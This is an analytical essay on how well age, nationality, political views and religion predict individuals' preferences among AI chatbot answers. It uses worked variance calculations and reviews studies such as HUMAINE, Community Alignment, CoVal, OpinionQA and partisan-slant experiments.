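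Prolific's preferred alternative to demographics is judgement style. Among the 9,681 people who made at least two comparisons, individuals repeated the same pattern 2.7 times as often as expected by chance, across different topics and pairs of models. This is good evidence of a stable habit, but the habit may reflect how people fill in forms rather than what they prefer. Someone who clicks "tie" whenever a question seems hard will produce many focus votes regardless of the models' outputs. Consistent with this, a rater's history helped Prolific predict whether that person would call a tie, but not which model they would pick.

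The update also reports that, for the model pairs with the most comparisons, a model's share of the votes differs by 25 to 40 percentage points between judgement styles, far more than between demographic groups. This comparison isn't a fair test of demographics, because a person's age is known before they vote, while their judgement style comes from the vote itself. Suppose model A writes better and model B is more accurate. People who pick A will tend to say that it won on style, and people who pick B that it won on accuracy. Sorting the votes by reason will separate A's supporters from B's almost perfectly, but only after they have voted. Prolific acknowledges that a judgement style describes a vote and doesn't predict it. The company plans to recontact participants and measure their psychology and attitudes to AI separately, which is a fairer test. Another is to test whether value profiles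 (descriptions of a person's values inferred from earlier ratings) predict later choices.

### How a small tilt reorders a leaderboard

Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of an equally large group prefer answer X to answer Y. Overall, half of the people prefer X, so the variance of the choice is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.05 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.05² = 0.0025. Group membership therefore explains 1% of the variance.

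Knowing the group raises a predictor's accuracy from 50% to 55%, the largest gain that a ten-point gap between two equally sized groups can produce.

A survey of 1,000 people from each group would nevertheless detect the difference easily. The gap divided by its standard error is

$$\frac{0.55 - 0.45}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.55 \times 0.45 / 1000}} \approx 4.5$$

Chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than once in 100,000 surveys.

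A poll of the first group shows how the same 55% can be a poor guide to one person and a very good guide to a crowd:

| People polled | Chance that most of them prefer X |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

A company choosing one chatbot for a million members of this group should clearly pick X, because 550,000 of them would prefer its answer, although the other 450,000 would prefer Y's.

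The same arithmetic explains why rater profiles might add nothing to HUMAINE's 66% even if groups do differ. A hypothetical predictor whose confidence in its picks ranges evenly from 50% to 82% would be right 66% of the time on average. If half of the people lean five points further towards its pick than it predicts, and the other half lean five points away, knowing which half a person belongs to changes the best guess only when the predictor's confidence is below 55%, which is about one vote in six, and only for the half who lean away. Accuracy rises from 66% to about 66.4%. Even with 50,769 votes, the standard error of an accuracy figure is about 0.2 points, so a gain this small could easily go undetected.

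A tilt of that size can move a model many places on a leaderboard. Suppose each model in the middle of the table beats the next in only 51% of decisive votes. In the Bradley–Terry–Davidson formula, a 51% share corresponds to an $\eta$ of 0.02 and a 55% share to an $\eta$ of 0.10. If a group gives one model 55% of the votes against an equally strong rival, that model gains five times the gap between neighbours and climbs about five places. In a group with the opposite tilt, it drops about five, so its ranks in the two groups differ by about ten. The gaps may be wider at the top. A leader that beats the runner-up in 60% of votes would still beat it in 55% after its $\eta$ fell by 0.10.

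Age moves the average model by 2.8 places. In this hypothetical field, a group could cause a shift that large by choosing a model over an evenly matched rival 52.8% of the time instead of 50%. If two equal-sized groups leaned in opposite directions by that amount, their rates would differ by less than six percentage points, and group membership would explain about 0.3% of the variance in votes between evenly matched models. The real models are unevenly spaced, so this is not an estimate for HUMAINE, but it shows that age can shift models by nearly three places on average and still be almost useless for predicting one person's choice.

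In Prolific's data, models from DeepSeek and the flagship model from Qwen rank on average three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models rank three to four places higher in the UK. Prolific again explains this as a small difference in each person's preferences, which changes ranks mainly in the middle of the table, where many models are closely matched and choices between neighbouring models are close to 50/50.

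Changes in rank are also a poor way to compare studies. If a leaderboard grows from 28 models to 51 over the same range of quality, the gaps between neighbouring models shrink, so the same difference in preference moves a model more places.

### How much of the movement is noise

When models are nearly tied, small differences in their scores can change their ranks a lot, whether those differences are real or due to chance. A stratum with 2,200 comparisons of 28 models has about 160 comparisons per model. The standard error of a model's share of the vote is then about four points, which is enough to move it roughly four places in the invented field above. The real rankings should be steadier than this, because Petrova and colleagues estimated each model's strength from everybody's votes and shrank the group adjustments. But they report that many of the lower-ranked models are statistically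 indistinguishable, and swaps among those models count towards the average shift as much as any others.

The paper doesn't compare the shifts with those between random groups of the same size, which would show how much chance contributes. The shift for age is about twice as large as the other two, which is some evidence of a real effect, because the strata are of similar size and chance alone should shift ranks about equally for all three attributes. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a larger fitted $\tau$ for age lets more noise through along with the real differences. The effects of politics and ethnicity on rank could be mostly chance.

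Removing very few votes can change the rankings on other leaderboards. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model on Chatbot Arena. Removing two of the 57,477 votes was enough. In both, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th, and without those losses it moved from second place to first. Because this was a search for the worst case, it doesn't mean that removing two random votes would do the same. In a smaller benchmark with carefully designed questions and expert raters, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. The closer two models' scores were, the easier it was to reverse their order.

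One remedy is to report a range of plausible ranks for each model. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) discusses building these ranges by testing every pair of models and combining the results. If a model's ranges for younger and older people overlapped heavily, a three-place difference in its rank would deserve little attention.

The problem is worse for individuals. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users and compared the results with the overall ranking. The average correlation was 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry method and 0.43 with Elo, a chess rating system that updates after each contest. They conclude that the overall ranking doesn't reflect most people's preferences.

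These correlations are weak evidence for that claim, though it may be right. The average user submitted 59 queries across 20 models, so each model took part in about six contests per user. A vote share based on six contests has a standard error of about 20 points. Even if every user had the same taste, noise of that size would reduce the average correlation to about 0.6, assuming the models' true shares had a standard deviation of 15 points. The two methods also give very different results on the same votes, which is another sign that a few dozen choices are too few to determine one person's ranking.

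HUMAINE has other limits that more votes wouldn't fix. It covers two countries, and the paper's adjustments leave out gender and education. As in PRISM, people chose their own topics, so younger and older people may rank models differently partly because they ask about different things.

Prolific also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells access to evaluators it profiles by demographics, behaviour and expertise, and its *Product Updates* presents HUMAINE as experience it now applies to customers' evaluation work. Prolific can sell balanced samples more easily if groups rank models differently, and behavioural profiles if judgement style matters more. Outsiders can't check the 66% figure because the company keeps the conversations private to stop developers from training on them. But the paper's votes are public, so anyone could use them to estimate how much of the variance in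 choices lies between demographic groups, which neither report gives.

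## Nationality and culture: differences within and between countries

HUMAINE compared people in the US and the UK, who may want fairly similar things from a chatbot. Nationality could predict preferences better across a wider range of countries. Psychologists have long studied how much people's values differ within and between countries, and their results give a rough idea of what to expect.

### How much of the variation in values lies between countries

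*Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) analysed three collections of surveys that measured values in different ways. One covered about 42,000 students and teachers in 67 countries, another about 42,000 people in 19 European countries, and the third about 85,000 people in 62 countries. According to a summary in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018), country explained on average only 2–12% of the variance in individuals' values. In most places, people ranked kindness and independence near the top and power near the bottom.

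The way people answer surveys could have produced this result. Someone in a very obedient society may compare themselves with their neighbours and report valuing obedience only moderately, which would hide a real difference between countries. Fischer and Schwartz tested for this effect and for national differences in how people use rating scales, and ruled out both.

In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) combined 558 studies that used Geert Hofstede's 1980 framework, which scores countries on individualism, acceptance of unequal power, competitiveness ("masculinity") and discomfort with uncertainty. They found a higher figure, with 16–21% of the variance between countries and the rest within them.

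However, each data point in their analysis was the average of a sample of people, so the figure has the problem Robinson described in 1950. Suppose country explains 4% of the variance between individuals, and other traits shared within a sample, such as occupation, explain 12%. The remaining 84% is variation among people in the same sample. Averaging over 100 people shrinks those 84 points to less than 1, so country explains 4 points out of about 17, or 24%, of the variance between sample averages. The 16–21% therefore probably overstates how well country predicts one person's values.

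Estimates from individual answers are much lower. Taras and colleagues cite Hofstede's own figure of 4.2% and a later reanalysis of the same data that found 1–7%. These estimates may be too low because answers to single survey questions are noisy.

Country predicts a person's values and attitudes better than most other demographic attributes do. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, compared 86,272 people in 60 countries on 22 measures of values, trust and moral attitudes. The distributions of answers from two countries overlapped by 84% on average, compared with 96% for two age groups, income groups or levels of education, and 97% for men and women.

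An overlap can be converted into variance explained. If $d$ is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, then for normally distributed answers and groups of equal size

$$\text{overlap} = 2\,\Phi(-d/2), \qquad R^2 = \frac{d^2}{d^2+4}$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point. An overlap of 84% corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.4 and an R² of about 4%. An overlap of 96% corresponds to an R² of about 0.25%. So for a typical pair of groups, country explains perhaps fifteen times as much as age or education, but still leaves about 96% of the variance unexplained.

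### The values that differ most

Some differences between countries are much larger than these averages. Across the same 60 countries, views varied most on sexual and personal matters such as homosexuality and abortion. Pakistanis found such behaviour least justifiable, while the Dutch and Swedes found it most justifiable. The lowest overlap between two countries was 6%. By the formula above, nationality would explain nearly 80% of the variance in views across two countries with that little overlap. Knowing whether someone is Swedish or Pakistani would help a chatbot predict whether they approve of abortion.

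Of the values Fischer and Schwartz studied, only those about conformity looked like good candidates for a shared national culture.

Countries have also moved apart on these subjects. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, examined surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. National averages diverged on 27 of 40 questions. They diverged most on whether homosexuality is justifiable, where their standard deviation rose by 141%. Answers on euthanasia, divorce and the importance of obedience in children were also among the most divergent. Most of this change appeared in the earlier surveys, and it largely reflects a growing gap between rich Western countries and the rest of the world.

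Australia and Pakistan are an example of diverging values. When the survey first reached each country, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, the figures were 18% and 49%. With equal numbers of people from each country, the share of variance explained by nationality would have risen from 0.5% to 11%. This is a large change in a pair chosen to illustrate divergence, but the best guess for any one person in either country is still that they wouldn't name obedience.

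Greenfield (2013) had expected the opposite trend, with cities, schools and the internet making countries more alike and the people within them more varied. If that were right, Fischer and Schwartz would probably have found larger national differences some decades earlier. Jackson and Medvedev's results are evidence against countries becoming more alike on questions of personal freedom. People within countries could still have become more varied, in which case the share of variance between countries might have stayed flat even as national averages spread out.

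### Attitudes to AI

*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) used surveys of about 42,000 adults in 29 countries and found that only 5–7% of the variation in opinions about AI lay between countries. The surveys asked whether people worried that machines and AI would take over many jobs, and how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car or having a robot operate on them. Opinions about AI could have varied more by country than general values do, because countries have had such different experiences with technology.

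The share of people worried about jobs ranged from about 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines, with an average of 60% across countries. These extremes look much further apart than an intraclass correlation of 6% suggests. On the usual definition for yes-or-no answers, that correlation implies that about 49% of people would be worried in a country one standard deviation below the average, and about 70% in a country one standard deviation above it. For most of that range, "worried" remains the best guess about an individual. For a Finn, the best guess is "not worried", which is right 57% of the time, compared with 43% for "worried".

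Magnus Liebherr, Ala Yankouskaya and Raian Ali asked over 35,000 people in 35 countries whether they would accept AI as a doctor, teacher or companion, which is closer to how people use chatbots. Dolan (2026) reports in *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion* that acceptance depended on how competent and autonomous people felt, and that it also varied by region. The regions most and least willing to accept AI in these roles were roughly the reverse of what Western accounts of technology tend to assume.

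Both culture and personal psychology predict acceptance, but this doesn't show which predicts it better, because in a survey this large even tiny differences between countries would be statistically significant. The 5–7% from the 29-country survey is a better guide to how much country matters, and robotic surgery is at least similar to the AI doctor.

*Conditional Values* (2026) used early data from 24 countries to study whether people think AI is good or bad for humanity. General optimism about science and technology was the strongest and most consistent predictor of their views. The paper also sorted people into eleven social profiles, but much of the variation in views of AI was among people with the same profile.

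None of these surveys asked people to choose between AI outputs. Someone in Finland and someone in the Philippines could disagree about whether AI will take their jobs and still prefer the same AI answer to a question about tax.

### Answers built to differ

Zhang and colleagues ran a preference study before collecting the Community Alignment dataset. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for it, in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of them in a local language and picked the best of four answers to each.

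Three of the four answers were meant to separate people with different values. For 70% of the prompts, the researchers based these answers on two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel had found to be the main ways values vary around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress physical and economic security, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal autonomy. Two answers took opposite ends of one dimension, and the third was balanced. The fourth answer was the default output of the language model Llama 3.3.

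The researchers scored each choice 0 for a traditional or survival answer, 0.5 for a balanced one and 1 for a secular or self-expression one, then averaged each person's scores. Their main analysis excluded choices of the default answer. Scores clustered around the middle, but in all five countries a substantial number of people fell into each of the four combinations of values, such as secular and survival. Every country therefore had people whose preferences matched the stereotype of another country.

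Part of that spread must be noise, because each participant saw only about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, perhaps seven on each. Someone who picked among the three answers at random would typically end up about 0.15 away from the midpoint. Some people who look traditional would look secular with another set of prompts. But this noise affects every country alike, and it seems unlikely to make five uniform national cultures look so mixed.

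The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and used another model to judge where the answers fell on the two dimensions. In English, nearly all the answers reflected secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of participants scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring model. The models' answers leaned less heavily towards these values in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

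### How similar answers hide differences

This uniformity limits which preferences a study can detect. Researchers normally generate the candidate answers by sampling from one or more models. When Zhang and colleagues did this for their 60 prompts, only 15% of the sets of four answers included a traditional answer, and 30% included a survival answer. A religious rater who sees four secular answers still has to pick one, so the data will show a preference for a secular answer.

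A simple model shows how this reduces the apparent influence of nationality. Let $x_i$ be an answer's position on one dimension, from 0 (traditional) to 1 (secular), and let $q_i$ be everything about the answer that people like equally. A rater $r$ from country $g$ gives it the value

$$v_{ri} = q_i + (c_g + p_r)\,x_i + \varepsilon_{ri}$$

Here $c_g$ is the country's leaning towards secular answers, $p_r$ is how far the rater's leaning differs from the country's, and $\varepsilon_{ri}$ is noise. When the rater compares answers $i$ and $j$, these leanings contribute $(c_g + p_r)(x_i - x_j)$ to the difference in value. If both answers are equally secular, this term is 0 and neither leaning affects the choice.

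Suppose the leanings of individuals vary nine times as much as those of countries, and quality and noise together contribute ten times as much variance as countries do when the two answers are at opposite ends. As the answers get closer together, the shares change as follows:

| Distance between the answers | Variance due to country | Variance due to personal leaning | Country's share of the two combined |
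|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 10% |

In the last row, a researcher would conclude that nationality is useless for predicting choices, and would also see almost no sign of personal taste. So when a study finds that country explains very little, this may be because its answers were too similar.

Nationality is still a poor proxy for an individual's preferences. When two answers are similar, the visible differences between individuals shrink in the same proportion as those between countries, so in this model country accounts for a tenth of the disagreement over secular answers however far apart the answers are.

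The share of variation in preferences that country explains depends on how the candidate answers differ. Suppose Indians and Italians disagree about how religious an answer should be but have the same range of tastes about length. If the answers differ only in length, country will explain none of the variation in the preference data, though it would explain some if the answers also differed in religiosity. This is a realistic worry because the models in Zhang and colleagues' study clustered at the self-expression end, and Jackson and Medvedev found that self-expression is one of the subjects on which countries are moving apart fastest. Ordinary preference data may therefore understate the effect of nationality, even relative to that of personal taste.

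Using more models won't necessarily fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues took the answers in PRISM, which came from 21 models, and tried four standard ways of steering a model towards each end of the two dimensions, but none worked well. The methods worked much better with sets of answers from a single model that had been told to write four responses together, representing diverse values. Of these sets, 60% contained a traditional answer and 53% a survival answer. The prompt didn't mention either dimension, so the models could evidently write such answers but rarely did so by default.

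The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. In more than 2,500 cases, at least ten people judged the same set of answers. This makes it better suited than PRISM or HUMAINE to measuring how much of the disagreement lies between countries, since people from different places can judge the same answers.

Comparing wide-ranging answers also introduces a bias, because it will overstate how much users disagree about the answers they currently get. It measures how strongly people would disagree if a chatbot offered them a choice between religious and secular advice, which few chatbots do today. That is the right comparison for a developer considering whether to write different answers for different countries.

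### OpenAI's public input

OpenAI also looked for disagreements about values. In its *CoVal* study (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 contested prompts. To make the answers differ, a model first proposed several views of the ideal answer, then wrote an answer to match each. Participants also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own.

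The researchers used these criteria to score new answers, then compared the scores with the choices of 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries. In both groups, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time.

The criteria carried over to new people from a wider range of countries, which suggests that they capture something widely shared. This is weak evidence that countries agree, because the scores leave nearly 40% of choices unexplained, and national differences could account for some of those. All three answers in the test were also versions of one earlier favourite, so by the argument above, people may have had little to disagree about. Hitzig and colleagues found that the scores predicted choices better when the answers' scores were further apart.

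The scores were much better at reproducing the crowd's average ranking, matching it on about three quarters of pairs. Averaging removes much of the individual disagreement, as it does with ratings of offensive text.

On average, about 17 people rated each criterion, which is fewer than one per country. Comparing countries would require a larger sample from each, for example to tell whether Brazilians and Germans want different things from an answer about universal basic income.

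### Requests that depend on the country

Country can explain little of people's general taste and still be essential for particular requests. For example, someone who asks how much notice a landlord must give needs an answer based on the law where they live. Suppose country explains 60% of the variance in preferences for 2% of requests and 1% for the rest. If every request contributes equally to the total variance, country explains only 2.2% overall. A developer who ignored country because of that figure would give many tenants answers based on the wrong law.

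Taras and colleagues similarly limit their conclusion to work-related values. They suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more of these values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. But they think country may be the best dividing line for language, food and traditions.

Local circumstances can also change what a shared value means in practice. Hanel, Maio and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the UK to describe situations in which values such as equality or protecting the environment mattered. The examples varied a great deal within each country, but also differed between countries in several clear ways. In a second study, 677 participants could match examples from abroad to the right value, so they understood the values in much the same way. The paper also cites research in which Turks valued equality as highly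 as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less.

Surveys of abstract values may understate how much country affects which answers a chatbot's users prefer. Two people who both want advice on protecting the environment could expect different suggestions if one lives where water is scarce and the other where recycling is routine.

Much of this, however, concerns where a person is, and nationality can be a poor guide to that. An Indian student renting in Berlin, for example, needs information about German tenancy law. The relevant place may also appear in the question, as in a CoVal prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. That prompt makes it clear that the answer should be about Senegal, whoever is asking, but the criteria for how to write it conflicted. One was to include Islamic context, and another was to leave out religious commentary unless the user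 had asked for it.

### Language and recruitment

Comparisons between countries usually compare languages as well. Zhang and colleagues had the answers in their study professionally translated into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, but a balanced answer in English may sound cold or preachy in another language. If Italians avoid it for that reason, their reaction to the translation will look like an Italian preference in the data. Models' answers also express different values in Hindi than in English, so when people write their own prompts, Indian users who write in Hindi may be judging different kinds of answers from those who write in English.

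Cultural differences within a country can also follow language. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) surveyed people in Switzerland about using AI for decisions such as setting insurance premiums or releasing prisoners. In the second of two surveys, people in the French-speaking region were less accepting than those in the German-speaking region in all seven scenarios, by 0.21 to 0.57 points on a five-point scale, and six of the differences were statistically significant. But differences of this size help little in predicting an individual's answers. If a quarter of people live in the French-speaking region and answers have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a gap of 0.3 points explains about 1% of the variance.

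Recruitment can make countries look more similar or more different than they are. A Chilean who speaks English and does paid studies online, as PRISM's participants did, may be more like an American rater than most Chileans are, which would make countries look too similar. Countries can look too different when their samples contain different kinds of people, such as mostly students in one and mostly managers in another.

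Researchers often match samples from different countries on age, education and occupation, so that any remaining gap in preferences is due to country. But if users in one country are much younger on average, a developer who knows only a user's country can infer something about their age and use that to predict their preferences. Matching removes this information, so it may understate how well country predicts preferences in practice.

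The timing of a survey also matters, especially for opinions about AI. Bautista and colleagues' survey ran in 29 countries at different times between late 2022 and early 2026, with methods that varied by country. Some of the 5–7% between countries may reflect whether people answered before they had heard of ChatGPT or after years of using it.

Separating the effects of language and nationality requires people who could have answered in more than one language. In the five-country study, Indian participants used either Hindi or English, but those who prefer English probably differ from the rest in education and income. Researchers could instead randomly assign bilingual Indians to Hindi or English. Any difference between the two groups' choices would then come from the language. Comparing the English group with Americans who saw the same answers would remove the effect of translation.

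## Political views and religion

Political views are attitudinal attributes, which describe what people think, rather than demographic attributes such as age or gender. Most people who call themselves conservative hold conservative opinions, either because those opinions led them to the label or because they took up their party's positions later. A researcher who uses the label to predict someone's view on gun control is therefore partly using that person's other opinions to predict it.

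The label can still be useful to a developer, because one word may replace dozens of questions. But a label that predicts preferences well is weak evidence that people with similar backgrounds want similar things.

### How much a political label summarises

In a 2019 survey of 9,895 American adults, Pew Research Center found an average gap of 39 percentage points between Republicans and Democrats across 30 political values. The next largest gap, between racial groups, was 17 points, according to Courthouse News. Across an earlier set of ten values, Pew found a gap of 10 points between people under 50 and those 50 and over.

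A 10-point gap, as in the earlier example of answers X and Y, explains about 1% of the variance. By the same arithmetic, a 39-point gap explains about 15%, and guessing a person's view from their party is correct about 70% of the time.

The party gap also changes over time. Pew Research Center reports that the gap on the ten values grew from 15 points in 1994 to 36, which by the same conversion is a rise from about 2% to 13% of the variance. A figure for party's predictive power therefore applies only to the country and period in which it was measured.

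Even on political questions, party labels leave most of the variation in people's answers unexplained. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) analysed the answers of 60,000 Americans to 46 survey questions and computed the single left–right score that best summarised them. That score explained 32% of the variation. No other single number could explain more in a linear model, so a two-party label must leave at least 68% unexplained. Members of the same party can also disagree sharply. In Pew's 2019 survey, conservative Republicans were nearly 30 percentage points less likely than other Republicans to say that legalising same-sex marriage had been good for society.

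### Predicting votes

Voting research shows the contrast between the two kinds of attribute most clearly. Kim and Zilinsky (2022), in *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, used American election surveys from 1952 to 2020 to predict whether people voted for the Democratic or the Republican presidential candidate. For each election, they fitted a random forest to 80% of the voters and tested it on the rest. A random forest combines many decision trees and can account for combinations of attributes.

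Age, gender, race, education and income together predicted 63.9% of votes correctly. Adding religion, church attendance, region, marital status and several other attributes raised this to 67.4%. Logistic regression, a simpler method, did about as well. These figures overstate how much demographics help in landslide years such as 1972 and 1984, when guessing that everyone voted for the winner would have been right roughly 60% of the time.

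When Kim and Zilinsky added party identification to the five basic attributes, accuracy in predicting votes generally reached at least 90% from 1996 onwards. Adding people's positions on issues as well raised accuracy by only 0.5 points on average. In most years, demographics and issue positions together predicted votes less accurately than demographics and party. Party loyalty probably also explains much of Hu and Collier's 71.9% figure for votes in 2012.

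But asking people which party they belong to is almost the same as asking how they vote. The 90% figure shows that American voters are loyal to their parties. It is not a reason to expect similar accuracy on questions where the parties have no position, such as whether a recipe should be written as a numbered list.

Kim and Zilinsky also argue that demographics have not become more predictive since 1952, because accuracy shows no significant trend. That conclusion depends on the measure, since they report in a footnote that the AUC rose significantly. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a random Republican voter a higher probability of voting Republican than it gives a random Democratic voter. It rose by 0.0019 a year, or about 0.13 over the whole period, which is a large increase on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Demographic models seem to have become better at ranking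 voters by their likely choice without becoming much more accurate at guessing each voter's choice.

People can disagree strongly about race or gender even when demographic groups don't differ strongly in their views. *Polarized About Not By Race and Gender* (2025) argues that the racial and gender gaps in American voting have changed little in recent decades, while attitudes towards race and gender divide voters more than ever. A white voter's opinions about racism may therefore predict their politics better than their race does.

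### OpinionQA and its limits

Much research on AI and group opinion uses OpinionQA, a dataset in which political labels have an unusual advantage. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) introduced the dataset, which contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew surveys of Americans, each answered by thousands of people. The questions cover topics from guns to personal relationships. The paper compares language models' answers with those of 60 groups, defined by attributes such as age, income, party, ideology and religion.

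Their measure of agreement between two groups, or between a group and a model, is

$$\mathcal{A}(D_1, D_2) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N_q-1}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions, $D_1(q)$ and $D_2(q)$ are the two distributions of answers to question $q$, and $N_q$ is the number of options. $W$ is the average number of steps along the scale that people would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 means identical distributions.

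A model can match a group perfectly on this measure and still predict its individual members poorly.

In *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) asked GPT-3 to predict which answers individuals picked in the same surveys. GPT-3 was right 43% of the time with no description of the person and 47% of the time when given their demographics and political views. This information raised accuracy by 11 points on guns and 10 on political views, but lowered it by 2 points on what America will be like in 2050 and by 5 on gender and leadership.

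Hwang and colleagues also compared pairs of people, counting two people as like-minded if they gave the same answer to at least 70% of the questions they shared. Their figures show how much a shared ideology raises the chance of this:

| Topic | All pairs who are like-minded | Pairs with the same ideology who are like-minded |
|---|---|---|
| Political views | 16% | 38% |
| Global attitudes | 24% | 48% |
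| Guns | 45% | 53% |
| Automation | 13% | 15% |
| Biomedical and food issues | 11% | 13% |

Sharing an ideology more than doubles the chance that two people are like-minded on political views, but hardly changes it on automation. As evidence that opinions and ideology are only loosely related, the paper emphasises that about 80% of like-minded pairs have different ideologies. But that figure would be around 84% even if opinions and ideology were unrelated, because only about 16% of all pairs share an ideology. The comparison in the table is more informative, and it makes ideology look much more useful on political topics.

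Sorensen and colleagues also found OpinionQA to be the exception when they compared rater datasets, as demographic profiles added little on the others. They attribute this to the inclusion of political affiliation, which helps predict answers to a political survey.

These results may not apply to everyday chatbot answers. The surveys cover only Americans, and Pew chose questions about matters of public interest, whereas people often ask chatbots for help with writing an email or treating a rash. Santurkar and colleagues also warn that results from multiple-choice questions may not carry over to open-ended conversation.

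The surveys also measure what people believe, which can differ from what they want a chatbot to say. A Democrat who favours strict gun laws may still prefer an answer that sets out both sides.

### Partisans judging the same answers

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes an experiment by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, who collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies. The questions covered subjects such as the death penalty, school vouchers and transgender rights. According to *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025), 10,007 Americans compared the answers side by side, without knowing which model had written them, and made 180,126 judgements.

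Republicans and Democrats largely agreed on the direction of the slant. On 18 of the 30 questions, both groups saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and rated them as higher quality.

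Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports a later round of the study, with models released by late summer 2025. Republicans rated the quality of Republican-slanted answers higher than Democrats did, and the reverse was true of Democratic-slanted answers. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated unslanted answers highest.

Invented ratings out of 100 show what this pattern implies for customisation:

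| Answer | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Republican-slanted | 55 | 40 |
| Neutral | 70 | 70 |
| Democratic-slanted | 40 | 55 |

The two parties clearly differ in how they rate the slanted answers, so knowing a user's party would help a developer choose between those two. If the neutral answer is available, both groups should get it, because the average user in both parties would be less satisfied with an answer slanted toward their own party.

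People may call an answer unslanted because they agree with it. The essay doesn't specify whether answers were sorted by each person's own judgement of slant or by the average of many people's judgements. If each person's own judgement was used, the high ratings for "unslanted" answers could partly reflect agreement. The neutral instructions provide better evidence because the researchers used them to change the answers directly.

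Neither account reports how well party predicts one person's ratings. The published findings are about averages, and some Republicans and Democrats may well prefer a partisan answer. With about 18 judgements per person, the data should allow a test of how well party predicts the ratings of people whose data was not used to fit the model.

Knowing which company made a model could also change how partisans perceive its outputs. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. After the researchers told people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, more people in both parties believed this, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. What people have heard about a chatbot therefore affects how biased they think it is, and Republicans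 may have heard more about "woke AI" before the experiment.

A study of more general ratings found weaker political differences. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. Everyone rated answers from the same pool, so differences between groups didn't come from asking different questions. Conservatives rated the answers 27.9% higher than liberals did for sensitivity and 27% higher for emotional awareness. Ratings of helpfulness, toxicity and stereotypical bias didn't differ significantly by political views.

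The 27.9% is a smaller effect than it sounds, because in this kind of regression such a percentage normally refers to the odds of giving a higher rating. If a liberal had a 50% chance of rating an answer above some point on the scale, a conservative would have a 56% chance. With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, this difference would explain less than 0.5% of the variance. It is also a difference in how highly the groups rate answers overall, so it would cancel out when people choose between two answers.

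Ali and colleagues also measured how much members of each group agreed with one another about toxicity, correcting for chance agreement. Liberals scored 0.39 and conservatives 0.33, while women and men each scored 0.38. Even on prompts about gender, where liberals and conservatives differ, people who shared a political label agreed no more than people who shared a gender.

On some questions about AI, party predicts people's answers less well than age does. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 poll of 1,000 Americans, 59% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help decide how to vote, a gap small enough to be chance. But 48% of people aged 30 to 49 were comfortable with it, compared with 22% of those aged 65 and over. HUMAINE's model rankings also shifted less with politics than with age.

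### Religion

Religion is partly an inherited attribute and partly an attitude. Many people inherit an affiliation, such as Catholic or Hindu, and keep it even if their beliefs change. How often they attend services, or how important they say religion is to them, is closer to an attitude. A study that records only affiliation will put a daily churchgoer in the same group as someone who was baptised but does not practise.

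On politics in general, religion looks about as informative as age. Pew found that the average gap in political views between Americans who regularly attend services and those who don't had grown from 5 points in 1994 to about 10. In Kim and Zilinsky's data, religion and church attendance were among the attributes that together added only 3.5 points to the accuracy of vote predictions. Religion can matter far more on particular subjects. By Santurkar and colleagues' measure, agnostic and Orthodox Americans are roughly as far apart on abortion as Democrats and Republicans are on climate change.

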